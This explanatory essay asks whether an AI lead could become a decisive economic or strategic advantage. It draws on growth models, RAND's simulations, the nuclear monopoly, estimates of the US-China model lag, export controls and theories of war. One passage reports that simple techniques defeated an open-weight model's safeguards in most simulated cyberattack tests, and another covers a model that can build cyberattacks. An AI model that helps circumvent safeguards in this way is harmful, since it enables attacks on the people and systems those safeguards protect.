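Kokotajlo replied that copying would be too slow to matter. If the leader's progress ran 100 times faster than usual, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI to help them. Kokotajlo thought that AI six months behind the leader's would be far too slow during an intelligence explosion. Davidson accepted that this was plausible but pointed out that software improvements must eventually level off, after which followers would have AI about as good as the leader's. If the new factories and robots took many more years to build, the followers could still catch up.

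Their disagreement was therefore largely about how fast physical industry can grow. Kokotajlo thought that even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He conceded that the United States would probably catch up quickly if it had ten times as much computing power. Davidson added that companies whose machines the leader needs could demand a large share of the profits. ASML, for instance, could turn down a poor offer and wait six months to deal with the follower. Kokotajlo expected the leader to get around such a company by buying it or going to its suppliers.

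Davidson's calculation for a single company illustrates roughly how fast its capital would have to grow. He supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital, and has nine months before rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month, it will have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubles once a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AGI, it will have only $1.7 trillion. He later found faster doubling more plausible, since the company would have much better AI by the end of an intelligence explosion, but he still bet against it.

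Space might make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else. Suppose a leader has 90 per cent of world output when this becomes possible. If it stays on Earth, its growth will slow as its technology approaches its limits, and the followers will catch up. If it claims 90 per cent of the solar system's energy before then, it can keep its share. But a country with 60 per cent of output might get only 60 per cent of the new energy, especially if the others understood what was at stake. Davidson leaves open whether the first country to get there could take nearly all of it. If it couldn't, space could help a dominant country stay dominant, but it wouldn't make a country with a smaller lead dominant.

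### RAND's model of a growing lead

A lead might also grow through investment and experience, even if the leader doesn't have a majority of the world economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models this for RAND. The title is Sytsma's term for a state of competition in which economic feedback widens an early lead until the follower can no longer catch up. The term depends on whether the gap is growing or shrinking, so a small lead can qualify while a large one does not.

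The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and four gaps between them:

- **technology**, or how good each bloc's AI is
- **deployment**, or how widely its economy uses AI
- **hardware**, or how many chips, data centres and power plants it has to run AI
- **capital**, or how much other productive equipment it has

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. When hardware does not limit deployment, the gap in income per person is

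0.3 × *capital gap* + 0.7 × (*technology gap* + *deployment gap*).

Three feedback loops can widen the gaps. The first is an intelligence explosion. The second is what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, in which wider use of AI provides data and experience that improve it, and better AI is then put to more uses. The third is a hardware loop, in which the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it use more AI and earn more income. Imitation, saturated markets and the follower's own investment work against all three.

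In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over. The gaps then change each year by

*change in technology gap* = *a* × *technology gap* + *b* × *deployment gap*

*change in deployment gap* = *c* × *technology gap* − *d* × *deployment gap*.

Here *b* is how much deployment improves technology, *c* is how much deployment increases as technology improves, and *d* is how quickly a deployment gap closes by itself. The most important number, *a*, is the feedback from the technology gap to itself. If *a* is positive, self-improvement outpaces diffusion and any lead grows. If *a* is negative, a lead grows only when *b* × *c* is larger than *d* × |*a*|.

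Suppose both gaps would close by 20 per cent a year on their own. The lead then grows only if the product of *b* and *c* exceeds 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.9, as in one of Sytsma's illustrations, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows, even though the technology is diffusing quickly.

A hardware shortage weakens the flywheel, because a bloc learns only from the AI it can run. But if the leader uses its higher income to build data centres faster, the shortage holds the follower back more than the leader. The strength of this loop depends on how much each bloc invests. Sytsma considers a range from about 0.3 per cent of output a year, close to recent spending on cloud computing, to 10 per cent, which would resemble a wartime mobilisation. Slow investment in other equipment delays the growth of the income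 gap but does not stop a technology lead from widening.

### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. In half the runs, he assumed that capital adjusts quickly to differences in productivity, and in the other half that it adjusts slowly. He recorded how often the gaps closed and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

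| Head start | Capital adjusts | Gaps close | Hundredfold income gap by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | quickly | 20% | 46% |
| 3 months | slowly | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | quickly | 20% | 53% |
| 6 months | slowly | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | quickly | 21% | 57% |
| 12 months | slowly | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | quickly | 22% | 62% |
| 24 months | slowly | 20% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached a hundredfold, and the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's. These runs count as decisive economic advantages in the model, but a government in that position might not recognise its advantage as decisive.

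Technology was self-reinforcing in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Nearly all the others reached it through the hardware loop, and only two through the development flywheel alone. In a shorter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

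### How much the assumptions decide

These shares are not probabilities, because most of the divergence comes directly from the range chosen for the technology feedback, *a*. Sytsma draws *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values make up 62.5 per cent of that range, so about 62.5 per cent of the runs begin with technology that reinforces itself faster than it diffuses. In the model, the lead in those runs is bound to grow.

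In the published counts, 1,942 of the 4,000 runs had self-reinforcing technology and reached a hundredfold gap. About 2,500 runs should have had such technology, so roughly 78 per cent of them reached that gap, compared with 82 of the other 1,500 or so, or about 5 per cent. Someone who thinks self-reinforcement is less likely can reweight the two groups to see how the result would change, keeping everything else in the model the same.

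| Assumed chance of self-reinforcing technology | Runs that reach a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 62.5% (the range in the model) | 51% |
| 100% | 78% |

The lower end of the range has much stronger evidence than the upper end. It rests on studies of how quickly research results lose their value. For the upper end, Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. This calculation also seems to mix up two quantities. Its result is the amount by which the gap grows each year, but the model multiplies that amount by the gap itself, so a larger gap grows faster than the calculation supports.

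The results also depend on the ranges for *b* and *c*, which Sytsma sets at 0 to 1 because nobody has measured them. With these ranges, about 86 per cent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology would still diverge if hardware were always plentiful. Hardware shortages are probably the main reason that more of these runs converge. The model also keeps the strength of catch-up constant, although a follower might learn faster when there is more to copy. Sytsma notes that adding this effect would make divergence less common, and that the gap would become large but limited instead of growing endlessly.

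Another strong assumption is that AI can replace human labour perfectly, with each unit of AI doing the work of 1 to 16 people. If people still did a tenth of every job at the old pace, Amdahl's law would limit the gain in output per worker to tenfold, so deployment alone could not produce a hundredfold gap. Sytsma finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible when AI is an imperfect substitute, but that deployment has a weaker effect while human work remains important.

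The model also leaves out other countries. A real follower could form an alliance, share its chips and research, or buy AI from a third country. A real leader could have allies too, so the omission could bias the result in either direction. The model has no wars, and neither bloc loses control of its AI. It is most useful for showing that a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion, and that the follower may not catch up even if the technology spreads. It gives little help in judging how likely either outcome is.

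### Could the follower stop it in time?

Sytsma also repeated the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, but let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. Under the first policy, which he calls full-stack denial, the follower slows the leader's AI research and restricts its access to chips and other hardware. Under the second, ecosystem containment, it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

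| Strong version of each policy | Hundredfold gap avoided, intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, no intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

In an intelligence explosion, even strong denial mostly failed, and when it did, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Starting it earlier raised its success rate to about 25 per cent. Without an intelligence explosion, denial usually worked, and even a medium version succeeded 67 per cent of the time. These later figures come from only about 80 runs.

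Late action fails in an intelligence explosion partly because of how Sytsma models the policy. Strong denial lowers *a* by 0.06, but *a* can be as high as 0.50, so the technology stays self-reinforcing in most of these runs. A follower that could shut down the leader's automated research might do much better, though sabotage on that scale could start a war. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That conclusion fits the runs with an intelligence explosion better than the others, in which strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

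A government that wanted to act early would need to know which loop was operating. Sytsma suggests watching how fast each side puts AI to use, how heavily it invests in hardware, and how much its AI improves through use. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that private investment in AI between 2013 and 2024 came to more than $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the whole European Union. A difference like this could set off the hardware loop, but showing that the loop has started would require evidence that the investment was producing enough extra income to pay for an even larger lead.

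### Would the richest state control the others?

Sytsma does not claim that a decisive economic advantage would let the leader force others to obey. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but both countries have nuclear weapons and the United States cannot dictate to either. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) treats faster growth as one of five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. It notes that a state would first have to apply AGI to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable.

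Still, an income gap of a hundredfold would be far larger than any between great powers today. A leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend as much each year as the follower produced in ten years. It could afford to try many military technologies at once, and to keep trying for decades. But to control a nuclear-armed follower, it would have to find a technology that could prevent retaliation.

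## How long do technology leads last?

The closest historical test of a decisive lead is the American nuclear monopoly. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates it from the first atomic test, on 16 July 1945, to the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949. For those four years and six weeks, no rival could retaliate against an American nuclear attack with nuclear weapons.

Most officials expected the monopoly to last much longer. The defence magazine War on the Rocks reports that American intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, predicted 20 years, and that President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one. *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected the mid to late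 1950s and that only the Air Force got it right. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw the project from Washington, also came close. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they warned the Secretary of War in September 1944 that a free country could not keep the secret for long. In a memorandum later that month, they guessed that a country with good scientists could catch up in three or four years.

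Groves had counted on a shortage of uranium because he believed the United States and Britain controlled nearly all the world's good ore. But the Soviet Union found more in East Germany and Czechoslovakia and learned to use poorer ore of its own. Many Americans were also wrong about when the Soviets had started. A RAND study described in Time magazine found that Soviet atomic work began at about the same time as American work and continued through most of the war.

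Espionage also helped the Soviets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was a close copy of it. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved them one or two years. Without it, the monopoly might have lasted five or six years, still far short of 20. Even with the design, the Soviets had to make their own plutonium, which was the slowest step. Their first production reactor started up in June 1948, 14 months before the test.

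### Why the monopoly did not become control

For most of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. David Alan Rosenberg's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982) lists 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to use. A team of 39 men needed about two days to assemble one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of a full atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. They did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and they thought its army could still advance into Western Europe. The threat to America's allies therefore gave the Soviet Union some leverage, even though American cities were safe.

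The United States achieved little when it tried to use its nuclear monopoly to coerce the Soviet Union. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with at a conference in London in September 1945, but Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, conceded nothing and joked about the bomb. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent Britain B-29s, the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, though these could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept up the blockade until May 1949, by which time the Western airlift had defeated it. He never attacked the airlift, perhaps partly because he feared the bomb. But a rival gives up much less by holding back from an attack than by surrendering territory or a weapons programme.

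American leaders also chose not to exploit their nuclear monopoly more aggressively. They rejected preventive war, and in 1946 they proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. Their restraint is hard to separate from their weakness, because preventive war was a poor option when they had few bombs. The option improved as the stockpile grew, to nearly 300 bombs by the middle of 1950, but the monopoly was over by then. A lead has to last long enough for the leader to turn it into usable power, and the American monopoly ended before that happened.

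The lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter, though its length depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first on 1 November 1952, but the device weighed more than 70 tonnes, too much for any aircraft to carry. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. In November 1955, three years after the American test, it tested a two-stage bomb like the American one, dropping it from an aircraft. The United States first dropped a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft in May 1956, although it had tested designs small enough to carry in 1954.

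### Why some technologies spread slowly

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require extensive reorganisation. Britain built the first one with a full flight deck in 1918, but few navies have ever operated carriers well, and the American lead has lasted since the Second World War. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation. Innovations that draw on commercial technology tend to spread faster, because civilian customers have already paid for much of the development.

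Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying weapons has become much harder. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build battleships as good as Britain's new *Dreadnought*. China has had far more trouble matching the American F-22 fighter, especially its engines, despite extensive cyber espionage. The F-22 runs on 1.7 million lines of software, compared with about 1,000 for the F-4 fighter of 1958. Much of what engineers know about making such a system work is not in any document a spy could steal. A country also needs its own laboratories, suppliers and experienced staff to use what it does steal.

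Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a technology first matters less than spreading it through a whole economy, which takes longer. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers the United States trained, who brought machine tools into one industry after another. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which had more people who could put computers to use.

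These theories imply different answers for AI because it has features of all their cases. A model's weights are a complete working copy, unlike the plans of a jet engine, so a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model at once, but improving it requires the know-how that Gilli and Gilli describe. AI is also a commercial technology, which should speed its spread according to Horowitz's theory, but armies may need years to reorganise around it.

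The United States is not clearly ahead on adoption, which Ding cares about most. Microsoft ranked it twenty-fourth in the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, while the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top. But having used a chatbot is a weak measure of adoption. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, only 7 per cent said they used AI significantly.

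### How far behind are the followers?

Several groups estimate AI leads in months. Epoch AI compares American and Chinese models on its capabilities index. Epoch's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index to compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, compared one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with American models in five fields, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

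Other estimates cover only the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The UK AI Security Institute published one in July 2026, which The Decoder describes in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry made another for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The newest general estimate, from the end of November 2026, is in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which does not explain how it reached its figure.

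| Comparison | Date of the models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American, general | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, general | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American, five fields | April 2026 | about 8 months | The Decoder |
| Open-weight behind closed, cyber | up to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | The Decoder |
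| GLM-5.3 behind closed, cyber | August 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Chinese behind American, general | November 2026 | up to 9 months | Tom's Hardware |

Part of the spread comes from how the lag is measured. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier leaders. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that counting from the leader just above understates the lag, while counting from the one just below overstates it. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, which put it between GPT-5 (150, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It was therefore between five and eight and a half months behind. Edwards and Emberson's average lag of four months likewise corresponds to a gap of 8 points, which takes about seven months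 to cover at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year.

The measured lead also depends on the type of test. The UK institute found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did only as well as a model from the previous November. The institute treats this lag of about seven months as weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests, but long tasks are closer to what a government would want AI to do.

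Percentages are easier to misread. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford HAI's conclusion that the gap had "effectively closed", since the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench test. A month later, on the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model scored 47, 28 per cent below the best American model's 65. These percentages can't be compared directly, because tests differ in difficulty and scores bunch together as models approach the top of an easier one. Chinese models may also have narrower skills than their scores suggest. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says this is likely for GLM-5.3, and that many AI companies buy training data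 for the particular tests on which they are behind.

The lag probably shrank from 2025 to mid-2026 and may have grown since. The UK institute put it at six to ten months for most of 2025. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Technology as a whole would have to advance 27 to 40 times faster than usual for even a nine-month lead to equal the 20-to-30-year technology gap of the Gulf War.

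Leads between companies are shorter than leads between countries. Epoch AI's scores and release dates show first place passing between OpenAI and Google at least six times from March 2025 to March 2026. Google's three leads lasted 16 days, about three weeks, and 14 days. Some of the margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so nobody can be sure who led on a given day, but every record-holder since 2023 has been American. Stanford HAI says the United States and China have traded the lead several times since early 2025, but it bases this on a leaderboard of people's votes rather than on tests of ability.

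### What shortens a lead

The cheapest way to catch up is distillation, training a model on a stronger one's answers. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of deliberately doing this to American models on a large scale. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on it. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so it can't begin until the leader releases that model, and imitation alone is unlikely to put a follower ahead.

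Stealing the weights would be faster, and would work even if the leader never released the model. But the thief would still need chips to run many copies or train a successor, just as the Soviet Union still needed reactors after receiving Fuchs's information.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they move. Some well-known researchers, including the head of Moonshot AI, have returned to China from the United States, but most have not. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. But China doesn't depend on researchers coming home. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work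 for Chinese organisations, compared with 32 per cent for American ones.

### Chips and export controls

Qian thinks a shortage of chips is the main thing holding Chinese companies back. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity is little use for AI without chips. In 2025 Epoch AI studied a sample of large AI computing clusters and found that about 75 per cent of their computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The sample covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so these shares are rough.

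A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the delay this could cause. Suppose the leader trains with five times as much computing power as the follower, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. If the follower's computing power stays the same, it matches the leader's model after ln 5 ÷ ln 3 years, or about 18 months. If the follower's computing power also doubles every year, it takes ln 5 ÷ ln 6 years, or about 11 months. Most of the measured lags are shorter than that. This might be because of distillation, or because Chinese companies put a larger share of their chips into their best models.

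The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have still stayed within a year of the frontier, partly because they could rent restricted chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on these rentals. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI, as Z.ai is known in China, has allegedly delayed its next models because it has fewer chips.

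This is the best evidence so far that the controls lengthen the American lead, but it does not show by how much. In the same months, American companies released stronger models and made their models harder to distil, and Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates its index. Each of these could widen the measured gap even if China's chip supply stayed the same.

The controls could also shorten the lead in the long run by giving China a reason to make better chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, and Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks progress on Chinese hardware casts doubt on how long American supremacy can last. The hardware gap is still wide. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can perform 50 quadrillion. China would need about 25 Ascend chips to match one Rubin on this measure,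 plus the electricity and networking to run them together. Groves was in a similar position when he wrongly assumed that a rival could not get round a uranium shortage. Advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium is to find, so this shortage may last longer.

### Leads that outsiders cannot see

All these measurements use models that outsiders can test. The leader may have better models that it has not released, in which case the public lead understates the real one. If the leader waits four months before releasing each model and the follower releases at once, a public lag of five months means a real lag of nine. The public lead could also overstate the real one, since Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

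One case from 2026 suggests that withholding a model may not lengthen a lead by much, even though it prevents rivals from distilling the model. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and let only selected defenders use it. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic researchers, reported that models with similar abilities had arrived. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of the researchers' simulated tests. Anthropic competes with open-weight models and has an interest in describing them as dangerous, but the UK institute also found that these models' safeguards were easy to bypass.

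The five months were still useful, because defenders could use Mythos Preview to search for flaws before attackers had anything like it. GLM-5.3 matched what Anthropic had in April, but Anthropic may have had something better by September, so its lead may have been as long as before.

Governments react to more than measured leads. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and got no clear answer. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months. That is close to the average for the previous three years, yet much of the public discussion treated the lead as nearly gone.

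### Is the AI market winner-take-all?

A company could also keep its lead because customers keep choosing the product that others have already chosen. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive to everyone as more people use it.

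Suppose that someone who prefers technology B values it 10 points more than technology A, and that each earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. Once A has over 100 more users than B, its extra users add more than 10 points, so even people who prefer B choose A, and B never gets another customer. Arthur proved that one of the two technologies eventually wins the whole market this way. Which one wins can depend on which customers happen to arrive first, so the winner may be the worse technology.

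AI has some of the features that produce this result. A developer pays most of its research and training costs before it has any customers, so a company with more users has a lower cost per user. If two companies each spend $10 billion a year on research, the one with 100 million paying users spends $100 per user, and the one with 10 million spends $1,000. Data from users may also improve the model. Switching also becomes harder once an AI system stores its user's history or is connected to a company's files and software.

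But customers in Arthur's model choose permanently, while a business that buys AI can often replace one model with another in a few days. Some businesses use several at once. Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool that competes with Anthropic's, built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one. Open-weight models also let companies skip much of the fixed cost, since somebody else has already paid for the training.

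AI companies' revenues have shifted too quickly for the market to be locked in. By the companies' own figures, OpenAI was earning about $6 billion a year at the end of 2024 and Anthropic about $1 billion. In August 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) put Anthropic's annual rate at more than $65 billion. OpenAI would have needed about $390 billion a year to stay six times as large. The market is still concentrated, with OpenAI and Anthropic far ahead of most other sellers, but being first did not protect OpenAI from a rival that started much smaller.

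Cloutier and colleagues say that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that produced Anthropic's growth. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, twice what OpenAI handled for software developers at the end of March. If buyers come to see models as interchangeable, prices will fall and the leaders will have less money for the research and chips that keep them ahead.

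Followers would suffer from low prices too. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns in the lead, so China would barely slow down if any one of them failed. But the Chinese companies are also undercutting one another on price. China has more than 1,100 language models, and Lea thinks its AI industry might not make a profit until 2030.

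## What follows from continued rivalry, from dominance by one power, and from agreement?

Because leads are only a few months long, continued rivalry is the most likely outcome for now. It could turn out well. The Cold War powers built about 70,000 nuclear warheads and never used one against each other, and competition usually makes technology better and cheaper. A world where several countries have similar AI and none can threaten the rest might be a good place to live. But rivalry could also end in a disaster that nobody wanted.

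### When one actor is enough

Some actions affect everyone but need only one actor. If ten companies each hold a dangerous AI model, any one of them can put its model on the internet for anyone to copy, even if the other nine object. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that actors take such actions too often even when they all mean well. Each actor estimates for itself whether the action would do more good than harm, so whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate.

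If each of *N* actors independently has a chance *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If ten actors each have an independent 5 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one of them acts is 40 per cent. With twenty actors it is 64 per cent. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, released some, thinking that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

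Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for example by taking a vote and keeping to the result. If ten actors each have an independent 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that a majority, six or more, are wrong is about three in a million. Real errors are less independent, because rivals may all trust the same flawed study or want to be first.

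Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. Much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. Most officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, presumably thought it wrong to do so, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites the concession in defence of acting without general consent. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it did some good. The stakes also matter, because ten useful leaks might make up for one harmful leak but not for an engineered pandemic.

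### Inventions that could ruin everyone

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). He asks what would happen if the urn also held a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

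He hypothesises that continued invention will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every person or small group from doing something terrible, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

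Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be 8,000 people, and the threat of punishment would not stop them. A weapon that let whoever struck first win safely would create a different danger. The Cold War became more stable in the 1960s, when both sides had weapons, especially on submarines, that could survive a first strike. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have attacked for fear that the other was about to.

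Rivalry also makes people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed it would not. Bostrom asks what the Manhattan Project's leaders would have done if the calculations had left a 1 per cent risk that would take ten more years to rule out. They might well have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would get one first. Such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a yield of about 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo test and got 15, because they had overlooked part of the reaction.

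Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. In his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. The lack of an observed trend is only mildly reassuring, since one invention could sharply increase the damage a small group can do. But Bostrom's image of the urn gives no reason to think that a black ball is likely.

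### Why a declining power might attack

War destroys things both sides value, so there is nearly always a compromise that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why states may fight anyway when one of them is growing stronger.

In his model, a rising state makes a new demand each year, and a declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war gets everything in dispute from then on. Suppose having everything is worth 1 a year, and each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so all the years together are worth 10. A war would lower the declining state's total by 2. The rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 60 per cent chance from next year on.

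If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2, or 5. If it waits, it gets at most 1 this year, if the rising state demands nothing. From next year, the rising state can demand enough to leave the declining state with only what it would get by fighting then, 0.4 × 10 − 2, or 2. Because that is a year away, it is worth 1.8 today, so waiting is worth at most 2.8 and the declining state attacks. If the rising state's chance of winning rose only to 35 per cent, waiting would be worth up to 5.05, and the declining state would keep the peace.

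In general it attacks when

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the declining state's cost of war, and *δ* is how much next year counts relative to this one. In the example, the left side is 0.24 and the right side 0.02.

Both states in the model judge each other's strength and aims correctly. The declining state fears the peace terms it would have to accept once it was weaker, not a later attack. The rising state would gladly promise to keep its demands modest, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several other kinds of war to the same cause, which is that power shifts too far and too fast for any bargain made today to last.

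German leaders risked war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since the Germans seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against this, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

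A decisive strategic advantage would be the most extreme shift possible, because it would raise the rising state's later chance of winning to 100 per cent. Waiting would then be worth only 1 to the declining state, and it would attack if its losses from fighting were less than 6. Losses from a nuclear war could be far greater. But a government might still risk one if it thought submission would mean something worse than losing the dispute, such as the end of the country.

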